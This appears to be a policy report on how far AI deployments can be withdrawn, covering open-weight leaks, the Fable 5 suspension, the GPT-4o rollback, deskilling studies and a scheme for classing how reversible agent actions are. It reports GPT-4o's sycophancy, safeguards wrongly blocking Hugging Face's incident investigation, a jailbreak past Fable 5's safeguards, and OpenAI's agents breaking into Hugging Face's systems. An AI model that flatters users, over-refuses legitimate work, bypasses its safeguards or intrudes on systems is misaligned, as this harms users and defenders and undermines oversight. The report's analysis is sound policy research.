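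Users also fine-tune the models they download, merge them with other models or compress them to run on cheaper machines. Each change produces a file that no longer matches the original, so a site that looks only for exact copies will miss it. Some of these altered versions are more dangerous than the original. According to The Insider and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, in 2026 people could download thousands of versions with their safeguards removed, and the developer of one tool for making them counted more than 13 million downloads.

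Updates don't solve the problem either, because the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone install a corrected version. A firm that has built a product on the old version may not want the trouble of switching, and someone exploiting the flaw has a strong reason to keep the old version. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

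Bengio and colleagues consider deleting the public copies a significant barrier to many casual misusers, who may give up if the usual sites no longer offer the model. But a determined person can still use the model if they find one remaining copy.

The same steps follow if someone steals or leaks the weights of a closed model. By December 2025 a leak had already happened, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They doubted, however, that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

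### Withdrawn models that stayed in circulation

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA language models, which had 7 billion to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to all the models on the message board 4chan. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users quickly put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face too, and Meta filed takedown requests.

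Meta's takedown requests had some effect on GitHub. Vice found that one user's LLaMA page there had gone offline. GitHub's published copy of Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, shows that GitHub applied the notice to a project and 402 linked copies of it at once. But a notice to GitHub could not affect BitTorrent, where CyberScoop found the models "easily available" that month. These accounts show that takedowns failed to contain the leak in its first weeks, but not how many copies survive today. That number matters much less now that Meta has published the weights of later Llama models itself.

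Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM 2, a language model its researchers published in 2024. The company deleted the model within hours, reportedly because the team had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the weights and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face. So even withdrawing a model on the day of release can be too late if enough people are waiting to download it.

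The most direct evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* (December 2025) reports that people discovered after the model's release that it could generate child sexual abuse material, and that it "was eventually pulled, but still circulates widely". The company Runway took down its Hugging Face page for the model. In aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user on the site's forum asks why the address no longer works, and the reply directs them to another page with the same content.

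Other copies remained on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. One archive, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes its main file as "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight would change the code, so anyone who recorded the original's hash can check the claim. The model's licence allows people to pass it on, so nobody had to hide this copy. Meta, by contrast, could claim that the people sharing LLaMA had no right to do so.

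A site's ban can also lead users to repost models elsewhere. Civitai, a site where people share image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models made to imitate real people. 404 Media found that users had organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and posted them on Hugging Face. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short grace period before deletion, which also left time for copying.

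All these models were in demand. Journalists notice when copies of a withdrawn model reappear, but an obscure model might disappear along with the only page hosting it, and nobody would write about it. The cases therefore suggest that a developer can't count on withdrawing a popular model, but they don't show that every published model lasts forever. A model can also remain available after it falls out of use. The archivists call Stable Diffusion 1.5 several generations out of date and say they keep it for purposes such as testing old software.

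The companies could use only deletion, site rules and copyright claims. A law that punished people for possessing a particular model might persuade many to delete it. But governments would have to enforce it on private disks in every country, and the people most willing to break the law would be the least likely to delete their copies.

### The case for publishing anyway

Many companies want governments to permit open-weight models despite these difficulties. On 24 July 2026, a group including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict such models prematurely. Ergocun's *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (2026) reported 25 initial signatories, and CBS News later counted more than 70.

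The signatories argue that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face was a recent example. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that month, the company wanted AI help investigating, but the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. This account comes from one company whose business is hosting such models, but it describes a practical need that the closed services failed to meet. Developers of closed models could also meet that need by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions.

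Open weights also let outsiders study a model closely. Researchers could try to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5 because Google and Alibaba had published the weights. The signatories say that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can find faults in open ones and develop safeguards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed a few days later, writing that it was "at least as likely" that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

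The letter's third main argument is that a customer who holds the weights does not depend on one supplier. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises the signatories' worry that a few closed models could become single points of failure. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had disabled two of its models for all customers worldwide after a US government order. A hospital or small software firm running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have lost it that way.

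Bengio and colleagues describe another benefit, for people whom the large companies serve poorly. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a university or small company can adapt an existing one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and can keep patients' data on its own computers.

None of these benefits restores the power to recall a model. If outside researchers find a dangerous flaw, they can publish a repair, but they can't install it on other people's copies. Defenders and attackers both keep the model permanently. Users are protected from a supplier's withdrawal only because the model can't be recalled, since a developer that could switch off a criminal's copy could also switch off a hospital's. According to Xinhua, the signatories acknowledge that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to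 trace or reverse.

The dispute is therefore about whether the benefits of a particular release are worth a permanent loss of control. They may well be for a model too weak to be dangerous, as Bengio and colleagues say. For a stronger model, many people propose judging its *marginal risk*, or how much the release adds to the danger from models and other technologies already available. If a more capable model is already free to download, withholding a weaker one achieves little.

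Small increases in risk can accumulate, however. Suppose governments allow any release that raises the risk of a certain kind of attack by no more than 2 percent over its current level. After 20 such releases, the risk could be about 49 percent higher than it was originally (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49), even though each one met the limit. Developers of closed models could undo some of the increase by withdrawing them, but open-weight models can't be withdrawn, so each increase becomes part of the baseline for the next decision.

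### Stages and tiers

A developer can keep the ability to withdraw a model for longer by delaying downloads of its weights. In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and checks for problems before each step. Users can chat with the model, connect it to their own programs or even fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and the developer can end all of this at any time until it lets people download the weights.

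Meta's limited release of LLaMA was the riskier kind because it restricted who could have the weights but still sent them out, and a single leak made the restriction pointless. A developer keeps the option to stop after a stage only if the weights stay on computers it controls. Staged release of this kind resembles the reversible adoption in Gans's model.

Even a long record of safe use on the developer's servers is weak evidence that a model's weights are safe to publish, unless the company has also tested the model without its filters and after deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards. Users on those servers go through the company's filters, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

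*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer opens a model only as far as credible evidence of its safety allows. The main obstacle is that developers share no standard for this evidence. One company can publish, with very little testing, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Developers also can't rely on licence terms to control what people do with a model after they download it. The paper cites reports that Chinese users adapted Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

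Some safeguards remain in every copy of a model's weights, particularly the removal of hazardous material from the training data, but the protection they give is limited.

### Hosts and borders

Governments can also act on the companies that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which can refuse to host a model or remove versions that people have modified for harmful purposes. This works best before a model has spread. Checking a new upload before publishing it may prevent the first thousand downloads. If the site instead deletes the page a week later, it may also face a campaign like the one against Civitai's ban.

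Export controls, which require companies to obtain a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, face the same timing problem. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control when they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints". The American order that led Anthropic to disable its models on 12 June 2026 was an export control directive that required a licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

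The government could achieve this because one company ran the models and could shut them off. An order to the developer of an open-weight model could prevent a future release of the weights or end the developer's own service, but it could not disable a copy in another country. Chip controls might still limit the use of the largest models there.

National controls are even weaker when the models come from abroad. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and KrASIA reported in August 2026 that the American government had suggested banning these models and that American technology companies had objected. A ban could remove the models from American hosting sites and law-abiding businesses, but it would not end their use in the rest of the world, and people in the United States could keep the copies they already had.

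China's government can act more easily before weights are published than after. Tech Policy Press argues that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and that it evidently did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Beijing also weighs the advantages of open releases, which have put Chinese technology into use around the world.

### DeepSeek's three levels

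On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers of open-weight models, published a policy that may keep some of its future models closed. A year earlier, Transformer had criticised the company for releasing a strong model, v3.2, without mentioning any safety tests in its documentation. DeepSeek still says it is committed to open weights, and Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the company has not announced that it will close any particular model.

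The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns it to a level. A model with modest overall scores can therefore still reach the highest level for cyberattacks. Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes the levels and their conditions:

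| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model used for comparison | DeepSeek may publish after its ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the leading models of any kind | Further risk analysis, tests without guardrails, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
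| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | No publication unless the analysis shows a recorded margin of safety below the highest acceptable risk |

At L2, DeepSeek must also prioritize safeguards that still work after release. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy and technical teams, among others. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

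DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to let people download it. Approval for the service does not extend to the weights, so customers might be able to use a model that they can't download. Liu explains that the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not come with a download. The company therefore turns them off when it tests a model it proposes to publish, and it tests every such model in all four risk areas. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), by Phoenix's technology desk (凤凰网科技), reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove dangerous capabilities.

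These arrangements put the hardest decision just before publication, when DeepSeek can still change its mind. Cheng says that after publication the company will follow public reports and research about its models and accept complaints. This may help it with later models, but it will not retrieve a model that has already been published.

The levels are a form of marginal-risk test because they depend on what other companies have done. A model that equals today's leaders is at L3. Even if its own abilities don't change, it drops to L2 when the leaders improve, and to L1 when someone publishes the weights of a stronger model. That could happen quickly, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Lowering the level makes sense if the stronger model is safe, or if people could already do the same damage with it. But a less careful developer can lower the requirements for DeepSeek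 by publishing first, and nobody can raise them again by taking that model back. The policy requires DeepSeek to record the cumulative contribution to risk as well as the marginal one, which could reveal the problem if the company gives the cumulative figure enough weight.

DeepSeek also judges its own margin of safety. It has commissioned at least one outside assessment, a study of a version of its V4 Pro model that the Chinese group Concordia AI (安远AI) published in November 2026. Cheng doubts anyone yet knows how to quantify the margin, and Liu questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The first model to reach L3 would provide some evidence, especially if DeepSeek offered it as a service, explained why it had withheld the weights and let outsiders check the tests.

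## What happened when running AI services were withdrawn

The developer of a closed model can easily switch it off. It is harder to know how much its users would lose, and whether that loss could become so great that nobody would do it. Most of the evidence comes from a few services that people lost access to for days or weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defending computer systems.

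That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then told the Treasury Secretary. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

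The order restricted only foreign nationals, but not only those abroad. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export, called a *deemed export*. The order therefore covered people such as a Canadian engineer in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and because Anthropic could not check nationalities, it had to shut out everybody at once.

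| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms |

Published accounts differ on how long the suspension lasted. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts 18 days, until the controls were lifted, and the Atlantic Council counts 19, until Fable 5 returned. Other reports round the figure to either two weeks or three.

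Some customers' software called Fable 5 automatically, so the shutdown affected programs as well as people typing questions. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find and redirect these connections. It warned that even switching to another Claude model might require a new review, because a company may have promised its own customers to use only models it has checked.

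### What changed before the models returned

Mythos 5 came back first, but only for a short list of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The permission was easy to reverse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

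Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks a particular kind of request. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly.

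Users therefore got back a slightly different service. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days people complained about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter limits on coding. Subscribers could also use only part of their usual allowance on Fable 5 before paying extra.

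### Whether the shutdown removed a capability

Anthropic ended a deployment on 12 June. The company and the government disagreed about whether this kept anything dangerous out of attackers' hands.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the jailbreak had uncovered as minor and already known, and claimed that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When the company later tested this, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. SC Media reports that more than 100 people in the cybersecurity industry signed a letter making a similar argument. The letter also listed Kimi,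 an openly available Chinese model, as an alternative.

Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic tested the particular flaws in Amazon's report, whereas the officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic describes that model as better than any other at finding and exploiting weaknesses. If the jailbreak gave access only to routine code checking, switching off Fable 5 denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere. But if someone could have extended the jailbreak to reach the model's full abilities, the shutdown blocked access to abilities that no competitor offered.

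The available evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic says that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of attacks, despite thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, outside firms and two governments. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. But the government did not publish its technical case, so outsiders cannot check whether it had more evidence. An independent team could have settled much of the dispute by trying to extend the same jailbreak to a wider range of attacks.

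### What programmers did without Fable 5

The suspension let Yining Hua, a researcher at Harvard, compare the same programmers with and without a leading model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Hua studied pull requests on GitHub, where programmers store code and work on it together. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting the change. Anthropic's programming tool normally adds a line naming the model that helped, so Hua could see who had switched models.

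She followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. In this method, called *difference-in-differences*, only the extra change in the first group counts as an effect of Fable 5, because an equal change in both groups over the same days probably has a shared cause, such as a holiday.

When Fable 5 was suspended, its share of the 297 developers' pull requests fell almost at once from 82 percent to under 1 percent. About three quarters of the pull requests during the suspension named Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the release.

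However, the merge rate had little room to improve, because developers in this group had already merged 93 percent of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out. Hua examined a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study and found that the author had also done the merging in 95 percent of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied. If Fable 5 had let people attempt harder changes or write cleaner code, the merge rate might not have changed.

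The developers had also switched to another strong model, Opus 4.8, which scored only 10.8 points lower on a standard programming test, and three days is too short for anyone to become dependent on a model. Hua's result is good evidence that withdrawing a single new model does its users little harm when a close substitute remains, but it can't show what would happen if every such model disappeared.

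One customer, the legal software company Legion, described a much greater loss when it sued the government on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because rivals would gain ground that Legion could never recover. No court tested the claim. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that Legion dropped the case after the models returned.

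### Rolling back and retiring GPT-4o

In 2025, without a government order, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. One likely cause was that OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement.

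OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the model anyway. On the night of Sunday, 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

This was a rollback in the strict sense, since OpenAI still had the earlier version and put it back. Users had had the update for less than a week, and few wanted to keep it. Restoring the older model did not undo the effects of advice people had already received, and would not have helped someone who had quit a job with the flattering model's encouragement.

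Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-5 was the better model by most measures, but many people protested. Some had built working routines around GPT-4o. Others treated it as a friend or partner and described its removal as a bereavement. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying customers. He later said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on.

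OpenAI tried again more gradually. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. By then it had given its newer models settings for a warmer tone. People protested and petitioned again, but this time the company went ahead. It initially left the model available to outside programmers.

In both the Fable 5 and GPT-4o cases, the operator could act within hours and a capable replacement was ready. A replacement that did the same work was enough for most of Hua's programmers, but not for people attached to one model's manner, even if the new model scored higher on tests. OpenAI's retreat in August shows that a fairly small group can make a company reverse a withdrawal, at least when the company has no urgent reason to go through with it. OpenAI may have had such a reason, since lawsuits filed in 2025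 alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and suicide in vulnerable users, some of whom had grown very close to it. The people most hurt by a withdrawal may therefore include some of those it is meant to protect.

Going without AI may also do some people good. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI for one day or two weeks. Those with the longer break became less lonely and spent more time with other people, although most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. But everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. Somebody who regarded GPT-4o as a partner would probably have refused, so the experiment provides little evidence about the people for whom withdrawal is hardest.

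### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy while the service stayed available in neighbouring countries. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in total, around the time of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Its preferred measure of output was whether a developer published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of a release fell by about half in the first two business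 days after the ban. Over the next three business days there was no significant difference.

The headline figure is uncertain. On an average day, only 2.4 percent of these developers published a release. The estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points, and its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the fall of roughly one tenth to nine tenths of the usual rate. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for developers who listed no organisation. The study also compared two days before the ban with two days after it, in the week before Easter, so national differences in holiday habits could have affected the result.

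Even if the fall was real, it may not measure what programmers lose without AI. After the ban, people in Italy searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user in Milan appear to be in Paris, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers lost time setting up these tools. If so, output recovered because people had ChatGPT again, and the ban is better evidence of how hard it is to enforce a withdrawal in one country. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, adds that the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

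Later studies of the same ban disagree about who was harmed. In their second paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less routine work. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compared Italy with France and Portugal, found that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by about 6 percent, with most of the gain going to novices. One study tracks output daily and the other weekly, and they measure it differently. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that researchers using such natural experiments can rarely see what each worker was doing task by task. Nobody recorded which Italian programmers had been using ChatGPT, for what, or whether they had stopped.

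### Skills after the help is gone

The programmers in these studies had learned to program before ChatGPT existed, so they could fall back on what they knew. A student who learns with AI may have less to fall back on.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned whole classes to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group used only textbooks and notes. Another could also consult a chatbot based on GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used a tutoring version, which had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and gave hints instead of answers. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without any help.

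During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent better than those with only their books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 percent better. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group did 17 percent worse than the textbook group, and the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. Many pupils had apparently asked the ordinary chatbot for answers and skipped the thinking that practice is meant to produce, and they did not realise they had learned less.

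The researchers assigned classes at random, so the chatbot very likely caused the difference. But these pupils failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had, and the exam came too soon after the practice to show whether they caught up later. The tutor's result suggests that the damage depends on how a product works. If a school withdrew the ordinary chatbot, it would find its pupils behind in the topics they had practised with it, but withdrawing the tutor might reveal no gap in their unaided work.

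Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker and comes mainly from a study of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths that might become cancerous. The most important of these are adenomas, and the usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

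Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), using records from four Polish centres that began using such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. After the system arrived, they used it for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after:

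| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the system arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the system arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the marks on the screen may search less carefully without them.

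The bottom row of the table is a reason to doubt that deskilling fully explains the decline. Randomised trials generally find that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, yet the Polish doctors found fewer with AI after the system arrived than they had found alone before it. Something else may therefore have changed at the same time and lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of colonoscopies in the records rose 74 percent, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier and looked less closely. The patients may also have differed in ways the records did not capture. Deskilling could still be part of the explanation if doctors had come to rely on the system so much that they searched less well even with its help.

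A comparison group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these causes. The study also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered if the centres had removed the system altogether, because the centres kept using it. If skill returned after a month of unaided work, doctors would miss more growths during that month. But a hospital could find it very hard to give the system up if skill took years to return, or if younger doctors had never acquired it.

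### Whether dependence could make withdrawal impracticable

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from individual skills to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if AI never advances suddenly and no AI system turns against them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence even where they have no vote, since they can strike, refuse orders or take their money elsewhere. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work, each organisation has a reason to adopt it, and one that holds back may lose to a competitor. But an organisation that no longer needs people has less reason to consider their interests. These effects reinforce one another,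 because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further adoption easier. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could be permanent.

Withdrawal could become infeasible for operational or political reasons. The operational problem follows from the step-by-step delegation that Shu and Wei described. Suppose a tax office with 1,000 staff replaces 900 of them with an AI system over ten years. The office could still switch the system off in a minute, but the remaining staff could then process only a tenth of the returns. If training an inspector takes three years, the government would be short of revenue for at least that long. Politically, even if the office could cope without the system, the people who wanted to switch it off might no longer have enough influence to do so.

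The short-term studies provide little evidence on the practical claim, because people in nearly all of them kept a substitute or could easily get one. Fable 5's users had Opus 4.8, GPT-4o's had GPT-5, and Italians had Copilot or a virtual private network. People adapt quickly when they lose one service, which is reassuring, but the tax office's problem arises only when people lose every service, or when those who could do the work have gone. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days and ChatGPT for four months when their users lost them, whereas the argument concerns decades.

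The studies of skill offer some support for the mechanism. Bastani and colleagues show convincingly that people can fail to learn a task when a machine does it for them, and the colonoscopy study gives weak evidence that experts may get worse at such tasks. Neither study is about an institution, and the results for the tutoring chatbot suggest that sensible design can avoid at least part of the problem. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), 15.3 percent of survey respondents expected a significant impact at work if "AI/apps" were unavailable, and 34.1 percent expected one in their personal lives. These estimates are not much help in judging dependence on AI, because the question also covered navigation and entertainment apps.

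On the political claim, the Fable 5 case is evidence that in 2026 a government could still make one of the world's most valuable companies shut down its leading product within hours, even without a settled legal process for doing so. But no hospital or ministry had yet had time to build the model into its work. OpenAI's retreat over GPT-4o is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because users' reliance on the model changed the company's decision. Even there, people influenced the company in the ordinary way, by complaining and threatening to cancel their subscriptions.

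*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they also assume technological progress will continue without interruption. Wars, shortages or public opposition could interrupt it and give societies a reason to rebuild human skills before the last experts retire. Competition might also discourage dependence on AI. An organisation that can run without AI for a week has an advantage over one that can't whenever a supplier fails, so some firms may pay to keep that ability.

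Researchers could measure practical dependence by arranging planned outages, in which a hospital department or government office works without AI for a set period and records what it fails to do. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether recovery was getting slower. Regular practice is also the obvious way to preserve skills, but occasional unaided sessions may not be enough. The Polish doctors still performed 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI after the system arrived, so if their skills really did decline, doing almost half the work unaided did not prevent it.

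## Undoing the actions of AI agents

An AI agent acts through software tools, so it can edit files, send messages, change database records and spend money by itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. If an agent has emailed the wrong price list to 400 customers, they still have the list after the operator shuts the agent down. Some mistakes are much easier to repair, and an operator needs to know which ones before the agent acts.

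### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?*, a November 2026 paper by two researchers at Two Much Labs in Singapore, sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
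| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Saving a new version of a project in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Adding a table to a database | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab, which may hold unsaved text | Ask every time |
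| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending a message to people outside the organisation | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action counts as R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or organisation the agent works for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A log of old values may meet the first condition but not the other two.

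The classes don't measure how serious an action is. A mistaken R2 payment can bankrupt someone before the refund arrives, while an R4 message may be trivial. Some R4 actions are serious even though they take only a few keystrokes. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) gives the examples of a judge publishing a sentence and a trader executing a trade. The consequences spread through institutions, where an undo command can't reverse them.

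The researchers also wrote a program that assigns a class to each action an agent proposes. It looks up the tool the action would use in a registry of 536 tools and starts with the class for that tool's broadest possible effect. It lowers the class only if the details of the request match a listed exception, and it normally treats an unlisted tool as R4. By default, the program asks a person to approve any action classed R2 or higher.

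### How the classifier performed

The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks of its rules. But the researchers had derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the result shows only that the classifier applies the rules as written.

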